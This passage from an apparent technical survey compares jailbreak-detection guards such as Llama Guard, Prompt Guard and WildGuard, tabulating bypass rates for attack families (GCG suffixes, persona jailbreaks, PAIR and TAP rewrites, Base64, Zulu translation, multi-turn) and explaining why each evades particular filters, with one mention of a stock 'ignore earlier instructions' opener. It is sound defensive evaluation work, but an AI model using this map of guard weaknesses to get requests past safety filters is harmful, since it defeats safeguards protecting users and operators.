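On JailbreakBench, WildGuard misses almost no attacks, but it also flags 45 of the 100 harmless near-miss prompts. Llama Guard 3, SusFactor and Prompt Guard 2 follow in order, each missing more attacks and raising fewer false alarms than the one before. Ranking these four requires knowing how harmful a missed attack is compared with a blocked customer. OpenAI Moderation ranks below SusFactor, which has fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

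WildGuard performs very differently on WildGuardTest, where it misses 15% of harmful prompts and flags only 5.4% of harmless ones with the same settings. Both rates at a given operating point depend on the kind of traffic, so they may not hold for another kind. WildGuard also has an advantage on this test because its developers built the test alongside its training data. SusFactor shares some of that advantage, since more than half of its training examples come from WildJailbreak. Prompt Guard 2 does poorly partly because it is meant to detect attacks, and so should allow harmful requests that contain no attack.

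0DIN makes SusFactor, one of the products compared, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. The near-miss prompts are particularly difficult for harm classifiers, and 100 of them give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for WildGuard's 45% runs from about 36% to 55%. The comparison doesn't always favor SusFactor, though, since WildGuard has fewer misses and fewer false alarms on WildGuardTest.

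The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures detection without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On JailbreakBench, SusFactor has an AUROC of 0.954 and Prompt Guard 2 has 0.946, with overlapping confidence intervals. At default settings, however, one misses half as many attacks as the other.

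AUROC requires a score for every prompt, but Silverstein and colleagues had only yes-or-no verdicts from WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. They therefore left both out of the AUROC ranking on JailbreakBench, but included them on WildGuardTest, at 0.898 and 0.807. With only one threshold, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts allowed, so these two figures aren't comparable with SusFactor's 0.878, which summarises all thresholds. A score was probably available, at least for Llama Guard 3, because the original Llama Guard's first output token provides one.

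Comparing bypass rates is more useful to an operator when every guard's threshold is set to block the same share of the same harmless prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet and colleagues, sets thresholds this way. Using a threshold of 0.5 for every guard doesn't achieve this, because different guards' scores aren't on a common scale, and 0.5 may be strict for one and lenient for another.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how common attacks are. 0DIN calculates that if 1% of prompts are attacks, about nine in ten of SusFactor's alerts will be false. Among 10,000 prompts, the classifier would catch 88 of the 100 attacks but also flag 891 (9%) of the 9,900 harmless prompts. The calculation is correct but somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes all harmless traffic resembles JailbreakBench's near-miss prompts. On the ordinary harmless prompts in WildGuardTest, SusFactor's false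 positive rate was 1%. At that rate, it would flag 99 harmless prompts along with the 88 attacks, so about half of its alerts would be correct.

### Repeated attempts

A bypass rate usually describes a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

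With *p* = 10.6% and ten attempts, this gives about 67%, so most attackers who tried ten times would get past a guard that stops about nine attempts in ten.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports these same two rates for WildGuard behind a text-normalising step. With 100 attempts per request, 10.6% of single attempts and 67% of requests got through. The 67% matches the ten-attempt figure only by coincidence. A hundred independent attempts at 10.6% would get practically every request through, so the formula's assumptions must be wrong here.

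The most likely reason is that some requests get through more easily than others. Suppose that a guard passes 20% of attempts for half of the requests and never passes the other half. The average bypass rate is 10%, and the formula predicts that 65% of requests will get through within ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. Putting an average rate into the formula always overestimates the risk when requests differ, because many of the extra attempts are on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

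Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. Each request has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · *N*^(−α),

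where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The parameter α determines how quickly the risk grows. When α is small, many requests have a success probability close to zero, and further attempts add little. An α of about 0.285 and a β of about 2.4, for instance, would produce both of the WildGuard figures, 10.6% for one attempt and 67% for a hundred. The same curve gives about 40% after ten attempts, well below the 67% from the simple formula. Other distributions could fit two data points equally well, so the 40% is only an illustration.

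Feng and colleagues tested their method on attacks against chat models. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text was less successful than a competitor on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Bypass rates could reverse in the same way, so a single-attempt rate doesn't reliably show which attack is the greater threat to a guard.

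An input guard's bypass rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold should give the same verdict each time for the same text, so sending one prompt a hundred times reveals no more about the guard than sending it once. The chat model behind the guard may answer differently each time, though. Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt takes a new sample of the whole process, which suits attack success rates better than bypass rates.

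Published tables sometimes compare attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts. Chu and colleagues generate one response per prompt for most attacks. For a method that varies the chat model's sampling settings, they generate 50 responses per question and count a success if any is harmful. That method's average success rate of 68% therefore isn't comparable with PAIR's 61%.

### Choices that change the rate

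Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons unrelated to sample size. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. They argue that success rates are comparable only if the studies define success the same way, use the same kinds of harmful request and give the attacker the same resources. Comparisons of bypass rates can fail for the same reasons.

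Studies differ first on whether to count a failed jailbreak as an attack. Wang et al. and Chu et al. include every attack prompt in the denominator, whether or not it would have worked on the chat model. Silverstein et al. include only those that worked on the chat model they were made for, which leaves 338 of a possible 400. They also decide against labelling the failures as harmless. A failed jailbreak still contains a harmful request that a good guard should flag, so that label would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

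Excluding prompts that failed to jailbreak the chat model can change the bypass rate considerably. In the GCG example, Llama Guard's bypass rate is 39% over all 100 prompts and 77% over the 13 that worked on Llama-3-8B. The second figure is more useful to an operator of that chat model, since the other 87 prompts would have done no harm. But it is based on only 13 prompts and would change with the chat model, so the first figure is a better measure of the guard.

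The model the attacker optimised the prompts against also matters. Wang and colleagues' GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts target the chat model and were produced without using the guard. For the guard, they are what Chouldechova and colleagues call transfer attacks, which are developed on one system and used on another. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. In Chu and colleagues' tests, GCG prompts optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded against that model in 51% of cases, compared with 27% for prompts optimised on Vicuna. For AutoDAN, the rates were 52% and 30%.

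A low bypass rate on standard GCG prompts shows that a guard recognises suffixes optimised to fool a different model. An attacker who also optimised against the guard would probably do better, but the standard test doesn't measure how much better. These bypass rates are therefore limited as evidence of security. They are more useful for comparing attack families, provided that none of the families was optimised against the guard.

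The average bypass rate across several attack families depends on how much weight each family gets. Wang and colleagues weight their nine attacks equally, although the number of prompts per attack ranges from 100 to 1,000. With Llama-3-8B as the chat model, this gives an average bypass rate of 59.7% for Prompt Guard and 70.4% for Llama Guard. Weighting by the number of prompts gives 49.7% and 72.7%, which widens the gap from 11 points to 23. Prompt Guard's average falls because the largest set consists of human-written jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, and Prompt Guard let none of those prompts through. WildGuard's average barely changes, from 35.2% to 35.6%.

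Silverstein and colleagues pool all their successful attacks into one overall figure. Three of their four attack sets use machine-searched suffixes, one from GCG and two from versions of a related method called DSN. Only the fourth, PAIR, produces readable prose. 0DIN reports that Prompt Guard 2 misses about 80% of the PAIR prompts and 2% of the DSN prompts, so its overall miss rate of 23.7% largely reflects how many of each the test contained. Weighting attack families equally or by prompt count doesn't reflect how often real attackers use each technique, and either average can hide the differences needed to judge how well a classifier detects families missing from its training data.

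## Measured bypass rates, family by family

Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Llama-3-8B and found that Prompt Guard and Llama Guard had nearly opposite strengths as input filters. Many of the human-written jailbreaks in the table are persona attacks.

| Attack | Prompt Guard: bypass rate | Llama Guard: bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0% | 56% |
| GCG | 8% | 39% |
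| TAP | 94% | 46% |
| Mean of the other six attacks | about 73% | about 82% |
| Mean of all nine attacks | 59.7% | 70.4% |

Prompt Guard missed none of the 1,000 human-written jailbreaks, so its true bypass rate on prompts from that source is probably below 0.4%. It caught almost none of the TAP prompts, which are fluent rewrites of the request. Llama Guard's three bypass rates are within 17 percentage points of one another.

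The two guards' rates on TAP differ by 48 points, well over the roughly 30-point difference that rerunning the attack seems to have produced elsewhere in the study.

The first three attacks are easier than average for both guards to detect. Llama Guard let through about four in five prompts from the other six: AutoDAN, LLM-Fuzzer, DrAttack, Bengali translations, and the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

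### A newer Llama Guard on the same prompts

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated six of these attacks with Llama Guard 3. Its system runs guards on encrypted prompts, so a server can filter text it cannot read. The encrypted guards reached the same decision as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, so the results should also hold for unencrypted use.

Two of the tested detectors need access to the chat model itself. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant answer and compares the resulting gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. JBShield looks for "toxic" and "jailbreak" directions in the model's internal activations.

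| Attack | Prompts | Llama Guard 3: bypass rate | GradSafe: bypass rate | JBShield: bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 1,000 | 33.6% | 59.9% | 95.4% |
| GCG | 100 | 3% | 77% | 72% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 21% | 4% | 46% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 39% | 42% | 52% |
| Translated requests | 315 | 37.1% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The detectors' bypass rates correspond to different false positive rates. Llama Guard 3 blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, GradSafe three and JBShield one. A stricter threshold might have lowered the bypass rates of GradSafe and JBShield considerably, so the table doesn't establish that they are worse detectors.

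The comparison with Wang and colleagues is most useful if both teams used the same prompts, and they almost certainly did for four of the attacks. GradSafe's bypass rates are identical in the two studies for the human-written jailbreaks, GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack. If each team had drawn its own sample from the same sources, all four would match by chance only about once in 100,000 tries. The rates for translated requests are close but not equal, and those for ActorAttack differ.

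With the prompts fixed, the difference in Llama Guard's results must come from the guard or its settings. The most likely cause is the version, if Wang and colleagues ran the original Llama Guard, as their name for it suggests. With Llama Guard 3, the bypass rate fell from 39% to 3% on GCG, a much larger improvement than the fall from 56.3% to 33.6% on the human-written jailbreaks. Even if the two guards missed entirely different GCG prompts, their disagreements would split 39 to 3 in favour of Llama Guard 3, which is far too uneven to be chance.

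This comparison measures the effect of switching guards but can't isolate the effect of the change in training data, because Llama Guard 3 also has a newer base model and more harm categories.

GradSafe missed 77 GCG prompts and 4 AutoDAN prompts, while Llama Guard 3 missed 3 GCG prompts and 21 AutoDAN prompts. Neither attack is harder to detect in general, so a family's bypass rate depends on the guard as well as the family.

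The bypass rate again understates the share of working attacks that get through. Of the 1,000 human-written jailbreaks, 143 drew a harmful answer from the unguarded chat model, and Llama Guard 3 let through 96 of those. It blocked two thirds of all 1,000 prompts but only one third of the ones that worked. Among the translated requests, it let through about 25 of the 30 that worked. For AutoDAN, the bypass rate overstates the share. The guard missed 21 of the 100 prompts, but only 2 of the 100 had worked on the chat model, and the guard blocked both.

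### Attacks with and without seed prompts

Chu and colleagues first posted their comparison of jailbreaks in February 2024 and later extended it to eight defences and nine chat models. Three of the defences are the first three versions of Llama Guard, which makes the study useful for tracing how that guard changed. The other five are Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, a perplexity filter, a reminder added to the user's prompt, and a method that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains.

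The table below uses their attack success rates, averaged over the nine chat models. Each cell is the success rate with the guard divided by the rate without it, which is roughly the share of working attacks that the guard failed to stop. These are not bypass rates, because they leave out prompts that would have failed even without the guard.

| Attack | Uses a seed prompt | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
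|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (persona) | Is itself human-written | 0% | 52% | 58% | 53% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0% | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| LAA | Yes | 0% | 57% | 59% | 11% |
| GCG | No | 21% | 67% | 49% | 30% |
| COLD | No | 87% | 64% | 64% | 56% |
| PAIR | No | 88% | 72% | 58% | 52% |
| TAP | No | 91% | 77% | 66% | 58% |
| DrAttack | No | 90% | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Zulu translation | No | 97% | 100% | 97% | 80% |

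Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the attacks that start from a human-written jailbreak and very few of the others, with GCG as the main exception. Llama Guard's results show no such split.

GCG and COLD both append optimised text to the request, but Prompt Guard stopped about four fifths of the working GCG attacks and only about an eighth of the COLD ones. AdvPrompter trains a language model to write readable suffixes, and 85% of its attacks also got past Prompt Guard. Most studies use GCG as their only suffix attack, but a guard's result on GCG evidently doesn't generalise to the whole family.

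The share of working GCG attacks that got past Llama Guard fell from 67% to 49% to 30% across its three versions. For LAA, which combines a template with a searched suffix, the share fell from 57% to 11%, all of it between the second and third versions. The results for AIM and AutoDAN hardly changed. Comparing the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Min and colleagues also shows that detection improved more for GCG than for human-written jailbreaks, but the two comparisons disagree about whether detection of human-written jailbreaks improved at all.

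The absolute rates in this table probably overstate how much Llama Guard misses, because its policy may allow some of the questions, such as those on political activities. That could be why about half of the AIM and AutoDAN attacks got past every version. Comparisons between versions are more reliable, because the questions were the same for each.

Chu and colleagues conclude that attacks without seed prompts are the hardest to stop. With all eight defences running together, the average success rate fell to zero for AIM, AutoDAN and LAA, but only to 16% for PAIR, 17% for COLD, 19% for TAP and 36% for DrAttack. GCG and Zulu translations are exceptions, because they use no seed prompt but were mostly stopped. The combined defences cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 2%, and the perplexity filter alone cut it to 9%. The success rate for Zulu translations fell to 4%, again mostly because of the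 perplexity filter. The conclusion holds better for seedless attacks written in ordinary English.

### Six filters on one set of requests

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) merges five public collections into 417 distinct harmful requests, pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, and runs ten attacks on them. Prompt Guard flagged between 94% and 100% of the TAP prompts, depending on the chat model they were written for. This seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that it flagged 6%.

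But Prompt Guard also flagged nearly all of the harmless requests in this study, so its detection rates don't show which attacks it recognises. The cause may be that the first version has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. If the researchers counted both labels as detections, they would also have counted ordinary instructions that the model labelled as injections.

This weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Xin and colleagues report that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and they name Prompt Guard as one of the two most effective. The other is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model they used as a detector without further training. It usually flagged more than 90% of attack prompts, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests.

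The results for the remaining filters are more informative. InjecGuard detects prompt injection, and its developers added training data to reduce false alarms. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter missed at the input stage, for attacks written against the chat model Mistral-7B.

| Prompts | Llama Guard | InjecGuard | OpenAI moderation | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 4% | 53% | 23% | 3% |
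| AutoDAN | 33% | 66% | 51% | 27% |
| PAIR | 13% | 72% | 27% | 9% |
| TAP | 13% | 73% | 29% | 11% |
| LAA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| DrAttack | 42% | 50% | 30% | 91% |
| CodeChameleon | 57% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| *Harmless requests flagged* | 6% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

Llama Guard and InjecGuard are a good pair to compare because each flagged 6% of the harmless requests. Llama Guard missed about one in eight TAP prompts, while InjecGuard missed nearly three in four. InjecGuard did better on CodeChameleon, which hides an encrypted request inside a coding task. It missed none of those prompts, while Llama Guard missed more than half and the moderation service missed almost all.

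The plain requests are the baseline for the other rows. InjecGuard missed 53% of these requests, which is reasonable for an attack detector because they contained no attack. It did worse on PAIR and TAP, so their rewriting removed some cue it had been using. For the moderation service, PAIR and TAP raised the miss rate by only a few points.

The study deserves somewhat less weight than its size suggests, because some of its figures look wrong. For prompts written against Llama 3.1, AutoDAN and DrAttack have the same detection and pass rates for Llama Guard, and again for Prompt Guard. Two such different attacks are very unlikely to match on six figures to two decimal places, so a copying error is likely. The results for o3 are also erratic. It flagged 99% of the AutoDAN prompts written against Vicuna but 23% of those written against Mistral.

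### Attacks spread over a conversation

Studies disagree most about multi-turn attacks. Min and colleagues tested three guards, and each let through at least 98.5% of ActorAttack's 600 sessions. Llama Guard 3 reduced the number of successful attacks by less than 1%. By contrast, Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 96% of Crescendo attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, and they conclude that filters can detect multi-turn attacks effectively.

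The Crescendo figures are suspiciously close to those for plain harmful requests.

| Filter | Crescendo attacks flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 96% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 96% | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation | 76% | 77% |
| InjecGuard | 45% | 47% |

All five filters did about as well on Crescendo as on the plain request, which suggests that the text they classified contained the harmful request in plain words. If they had received only Crescendo's gradual messages, at least some should have done worse. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect Crescendo as a user would carry it out. ActorAttack's near-total bypass is better evidence, although it covers only one multi-turn method, and a guard given the conversation in a different form might do better.

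### Rankings that hold and rankings that reverse

The ranking of attack families by how often Prompt Guard misses them is the most stable result. In the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, it caught nearly all human-written jailbreaks, most GCG prompts and fewer than one in ten TAP prompts. Prompt Guard 2 fit the same pattern in 0DIN's results, missing few DSN suffixes and most PAIR prompts. Not every attack detector follows this pattern. InjecGuard also missed most PAIR and TAP prompts, but it missed 66% of the AutoDAN prompts written against Mistral, an attack that Prompt Guard stopped completely in Chu and colleagues' tests.

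Prompt Guard and Llama Guard also rank consistently on two families. In both studies that tested them at usable settings, Prompt Guard does better on human-written jailbreaks and Llama Guard does better on TAP. On GCG, Prompt Guard clearly beats the first Llama Guard, but its ranking against Llama Guard 3 is uncertain. In Min and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 3 prompts and Prompt Guard missed 8, probably out of the same 100. Even if the two disagreed only on five prompts, all missed by Prompt Guard, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. Chu and colleagues' figures favour Prompt Guard, with 21% of working attacks getting past it compared with 30% for Llama Guard.

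DrAttack is harder for Llama Guard to detect than AutoDAN in all three studies that allow the comparison. In Min and colleagues' test, the bypass rate was 39% for DrAttack and 21% for AutoDAN. For the Mistral prompts in Xin and colleagues' test, the rates were 42% and 33%. In Chu and colleagues' data, more DrAttack than AutoDAN attacks got past each of the three Llama Guard versions.

Other rankings for Llama Guard differ between studies. Chu and colleagues found TAP harder to detect than AutoDAN for every version, but Xin and colleagues found AutoDAN harder, whether the prompts were written against Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. The two teams used different harmful requests and may have used different versions of the guard, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

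Studies also disagree on whether GCG or persona attacks are easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 39% of GCG prompts and 56% of human-written jailbreaks, but Chu and colleagues found that 67% of GCG attacks and 52% of AIM attacks got past the first version of Llama Guard. With Llama Guard 3, GCG is easier to detect in both sets of results.

The results for OpenAI's moderation service are the hardest to reconcile. Chu and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of every attack by 8 points or less, while Xin and colleagues found that it flagged about 70% of the TAP and DrAttack prompts written against Mistral. Differences in the harmful requests could explain part of the gap, and OpenAI may also have changed the model behind the service between the two tests. A bypass rate for a hosted service is hard to interpret without the test date and model version.

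## Why families differ: recognising the request and recognising the wrapper

A guard classifier can catch a jailbreak by recognising either the request inside it or the wrapper, which is the text around the request. It can recognise the request only if it can still read it, and the wrapper only if it resembles something in the guard's training data. Harm classifiers rely mainly on recognising the request and attack detectors on recognising the wrapper, so the two kinds of guard should miss different families.

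TAP and human-written jailbreaks fit this account well, though the other families fit it less closely. TAP writes new prose for each request, so an attack detector such as Prompt Guard finds little familiar text, but the harmful meaning mostly survives for Llama Guard to recognise. Prompt Guard misses about twice as many TAP prompts as Llama Guard does. Human-written jailbreaks wrap short requests in the same long texts. Prompt Guard misses none of these, while Llama Guard misses more than half.

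### Suffix attacks leave the request in plain words

A harm classifier can catch GCG prompts without training on GCG suffixes, because the harmful request remains in plain words. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the first Llama Guard flagged 61 of 100 GCG prompts, although its developers describe no jailbreaks in its training data.

It still missed 39, while Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed only 4% of plain harmful requests. The two tests used different requests and perhaps different versions of Llama Guard, so some of the gap may come from mild requests that it would allow even without the suffix. The suffix may also interfere with how Llama Guard processes the request.

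In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied such interference in chat models, mainly a small version of Google's Gemma 2. These models use a mechanism called attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last tokens before the reply, which belong to the chat format, gather the information the model uses to begin its answer. When the researchers stopped information from the suffix reaching those tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks that had succeeded now failed.

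They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at that point. Let *Y*ᵢ be the vector that token *i* contributes to the last position in one layer of the model, and let *Y* be the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The contribution of a stretch of text *T* is

*D*(*T*) = ⟨ Σ_{*i* ∈ *T*} *Y*ᵢ , *Y* ⟩ / ‖*Y*‖²,

and the contributions of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreak instructions, while the contribution of the harmful request nearly vanished. Damping the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, with little loss of general ability.

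Llama Guard is also a language model that predicts its verdict from the last position, so a suffix could crowd out the request there too. This is an inference, because Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test guards, and a suffix optimised for one model should have a weaker effect on another. Consistent with the inference, the GCG prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B were much more likely than the others to get past Llama Guard, but this could also be because their requests were milder.

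In Chu and colleagues' results, the share of working GCG attacks that got past Llama Guard fell by more than half between its first and third versions, while the share for COLD fell only slightly. Both attacks leave the question in plain words, so better recognition of requests should have helped against both. Meta may have added training text that resembles GCG's suffixes, in which case part of the gain against GCG came from recognising the wrapper.

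On the five open models where the researchers ran COLD, it succeeded in 45% of cases, while the bare questions succeeded in about 40%. This weakens the comparison, because many of the COLD attacks counted as successful are probably questions that the chat models would have answered anyway and that Llama Guard may reasonably allow.

### What a perplexity filter detects

A perplexity filter detects neither harm nor a known technique. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable a prompt of *n* tokens is:

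perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each token given those before it. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold. GCG's random-looking strings push the value up, so the filter needs no examples of GCG.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a perplexity filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The filter flagged 98.6% of the GCG prompts in the Llama 2 test set and 75.3% of those in the Vicuna test set. It flagged none of the 700 AutoDAN prompts and none of 25 prompts from PAP, an attack that phrases the request persuasively.

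Even within the suffix family, the filter catches only some attacks. In Chu and colleagues' tests, it had no effect on COLD or AdvPrompter, whose suffixes are fluent enough to stay under the threshold.

The filter also blocks most Zulu translations, presumably because the model that calculates perplexity was trained on little Zulu and assigns low probability to any Zulu text. If so, the filter would be as likely to block a harmless question in Zulu as a harmful one.

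One result contradicts this pattern. Candogan and colleagues report that the filter flagged all 150 PAIR prompts in the Vicuna test set, although PAIR prompts are ordinary prose and they state elsewhere that PAIR avoids perplexity filters. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter lowered PAIR's success rate only from 61% to 60%. The 100% figure is probably an error or a quirk of that test set.

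### Persona attacks bury the request in a long text

Chu and colleagues tested three sets of human-written jailbreaks. The prompts averaged 677 tokens, compared with about 15 for the bare question, so the request makes up about 2% of the prompt. The rest sets up a role, repeats the purpose of the role-play and specifies the form of the answer.

A harm classifier gives one verdict on the whole text, so a lot of harmless text could weaken the effect of a short harmful passage. *GLiGuard* suggests this happens when prompts embed a harmful request in an elaborate story or persona, whose length and sophistication "appear to dilute the harm signal". This evidence is weak because it comes from reading a selection of the classifier's mistakes. A proper test would put the same request into wrappers of different lengths.

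Length alone doesn't predict which prompts get through. AIM is the shortest of the three human-written sets, yet about half of its working attacks got past every version of Llama Guard. For Devmoderanti, one of the two longer sets, the share was 32% with the first version, 49% with the second and 15% with the third. Some personas may be easier to catch because their text describes the forbidden content the model is supposed to produce, which gives a harm classifier something to flag besides the request.

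Many-shot jailbreaking fills a very long prompt with examples of harmful exchanges. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that the basic form of this attack never succeeded against input classifiers, which is further evidence that length alone does not help a prompt evade detection. Harmful text runs all the way through these prompts, so the proportion of harmful text may matter more than the number of tokens.

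A story can also change what the request appears to be. One prompt that GLiGuard missed is a request for help with a thriller about a programmer who finds an unknown software flaw. A guard has to predict whether the finished scene would contain usable instructions, and it could get this wrong even if the prompt were short. GLiGuard's training data, from WildGuard, contains many jailbreak-style prompts built from users' own tactics, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the main cause of such misses.

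### Shared seed prompts help attack detectors

The long text that makes a harm classifier less effective helps an attack detector, because people copy popular personas from one another. If a detector is trained on some of these personas, others will contain much the same wording. Automated attacks that use the personas as seeds also repeat much of it.

In Chu and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard stopped nearly all the AIM, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and MasterKey attacks. All four derive from human-written jailbreaks, so Prompt Guard may have needed to learn only one group of related texts to stop them. An average over attack methods counts that group several times, which may make Prompt Guard's coverage look broader than it is.

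InjecGuard missed most of one set of AutoDAN prompts, so not every attack detector reliably recognises personas. Prompt Guard probably catches AutoDAN prompts because its undisclosed training data contained similar ones.

Recognising wrappers also causes false alarms. The GLiGuard model flagged a harmless request to act as an experienced marketer, apparently because it opened with a stock instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The model assigned the request to the harm category "unethical conduct", so the wrapper can affect even an output meant to describe the request.

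*GLiGuard* also compares the two kinds of signal. The model's basic safety label gave an average F1 score of 87.0 on five sets of prompts. Also blocking prompts for which the model predicted a harm category raised the average to 87.7, but using predicted jailbreak strategies instead raised it to only 87.2. Using both gave 87.3, lower than with harm categories alone, because the added false alarms outweighed the extra detections.

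The training labels partly explain why recognising wrappers seems to add little in this comparison. GPT-4.1 assigned jailbreak strategies only to prompts labelled unsafe and labelled every safe prompt "benign", whatever technique it used. The strategy output was therefore trained to detect harm as well as technique. It improved the score by 2.2 points even on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguously unsafe prompts. A fairer test would label the wrapper and the payload independently.

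### Encoding, translation, splitting and multi-turn attacks

A guard can miss these attacks because they hide the request and don't use a wrapper it has learned. More training examples would fix some of these misses but not others.

Chu and colleagues tested an attack that combines Base64 encoding with instructions about how the model should answer. The table lists bypass rates for this attack and for Zulu translations.

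| Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 with added instructions | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% |
| Zulu translation | 98% | 99% | 98% | 76% |

If a guard cannot decode Base64, labelled examples would at best teach it to recognise encoded text. It could then block all encoded text, but it could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 may have flagged 45% of these prompts because it decoded the request, or because it reacted to the unusual form or the added instructions. Measuring how often it flags harmless requests in the same format would help to distinguish these explanations.

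Encoding doesn't always defeat an attack detector. InjecGuard probably caught the CodeChameleon prompts because the coding task around the encrypted request has a recognisable form.

When a guard misses a translated request, the cause depends on the language. If the guard's base model understands the language, the guard may only be missing labelled examples in it, and sometimes it doesn't need them. Llama Guard 3 caught most of the Bengali requests in Min and colleagues' tests, although Meta doesn't list Bengali as a supported language, so its ability to recognise harm evidently carried over from other languages. In a separate study, it missed 76% of the Zulu prompts, which suggests that it understands Zulu much less well, though the two studies used different requests.

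DrAttack splits a request into readable fragments, which a guard has to interpret together. Training examples could teach the guard the attack's usual layout, but it must be able to reassemble the fragments to recognise a request split in a new way. SelfDefend, a guard described by Wang and colleagues, addresses this second problem more directly by having a language model summarise a prompt's intention before judging it.

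A guard can also miss a multi-turn attack because it never received the request. GLiGuard's classifier evaluates each prompt separately, and some of the prompts it missed are harmful only in the context of an earlier conversation. More training data or a more capable model can't make up for messages the guard doesn't receive.

### A small detector that missed every AutoDAN prompt

Candogan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, to detect attacks from the text of the prompt. The harmless training data consisted of 200 everyday instructions and 200 factual questions. In the test data, the model flagged 3.75% of the everyday instructions and none of the factual questions.

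| Attack | Training prompts | Test prompts | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | 300 | 97% |
| PAIR | 185 | 150 | 59% |
| AutoDAN | 200 | 400 | 0% |
| PAP | 5 | 25 | 0% |

GCG and PAIR had nearly equal amounts of training data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why their results differ. They probably differ because GCG suffixes look alike, while PAIR writes new prose for each request. The GCG result may also be somewhat inflated, because some test prompts probably shared suffixes with training prompts. The researchers' full collection has 2,042 GCG prompts but only 551 different suffixes, and they split it at random.

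PAP has only five examples, so missing data is a reasonable explanation. The test is also small. With none of 25 prompts detected, the 95% interval for the true detection rate extends to about 13%.

The AutoDAN result is much harder to explain. The detector had 200 examples of a family whose prompts are often nearly identical, so it should have caught almost all the test prompts. Candogan and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's short input limit cut off part of each prompt. But their sample AutoDAN prompts begin with the persona and end with the request, so cutting off the end would remove the request and leave the opening of the persona, which is what a detector needs to recognise the wrapper.

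The training prompts were presumably cut in the same way, so the detector should have learned to recognise these openings. It could even have used length alone, since the harmless examples were mostly short questions. Prompt Guard, also a small text classifier, stopped AutoDAN completely in Chu and colleagues' tests. A mistake in how the RoBERTa experiment handled long prompts is more likely than an inability to detect AutoDAN, so the zero result is weak evidence against the account.

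### A detector that learned each attack's effect on the chat model

The same researchers' main method, SPD, gives a cleaner test of whether recognising a wrapper depends on resemblance. It takes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the chat model's reply. A simple classifier then uses these 250 numbers, without reading the prompt, to decide whether the prompt was an attack. The table gives the share of attacks on Vicuna that SPD caught after training on one family.

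| Training attacks | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 34% | 13% | 83% |

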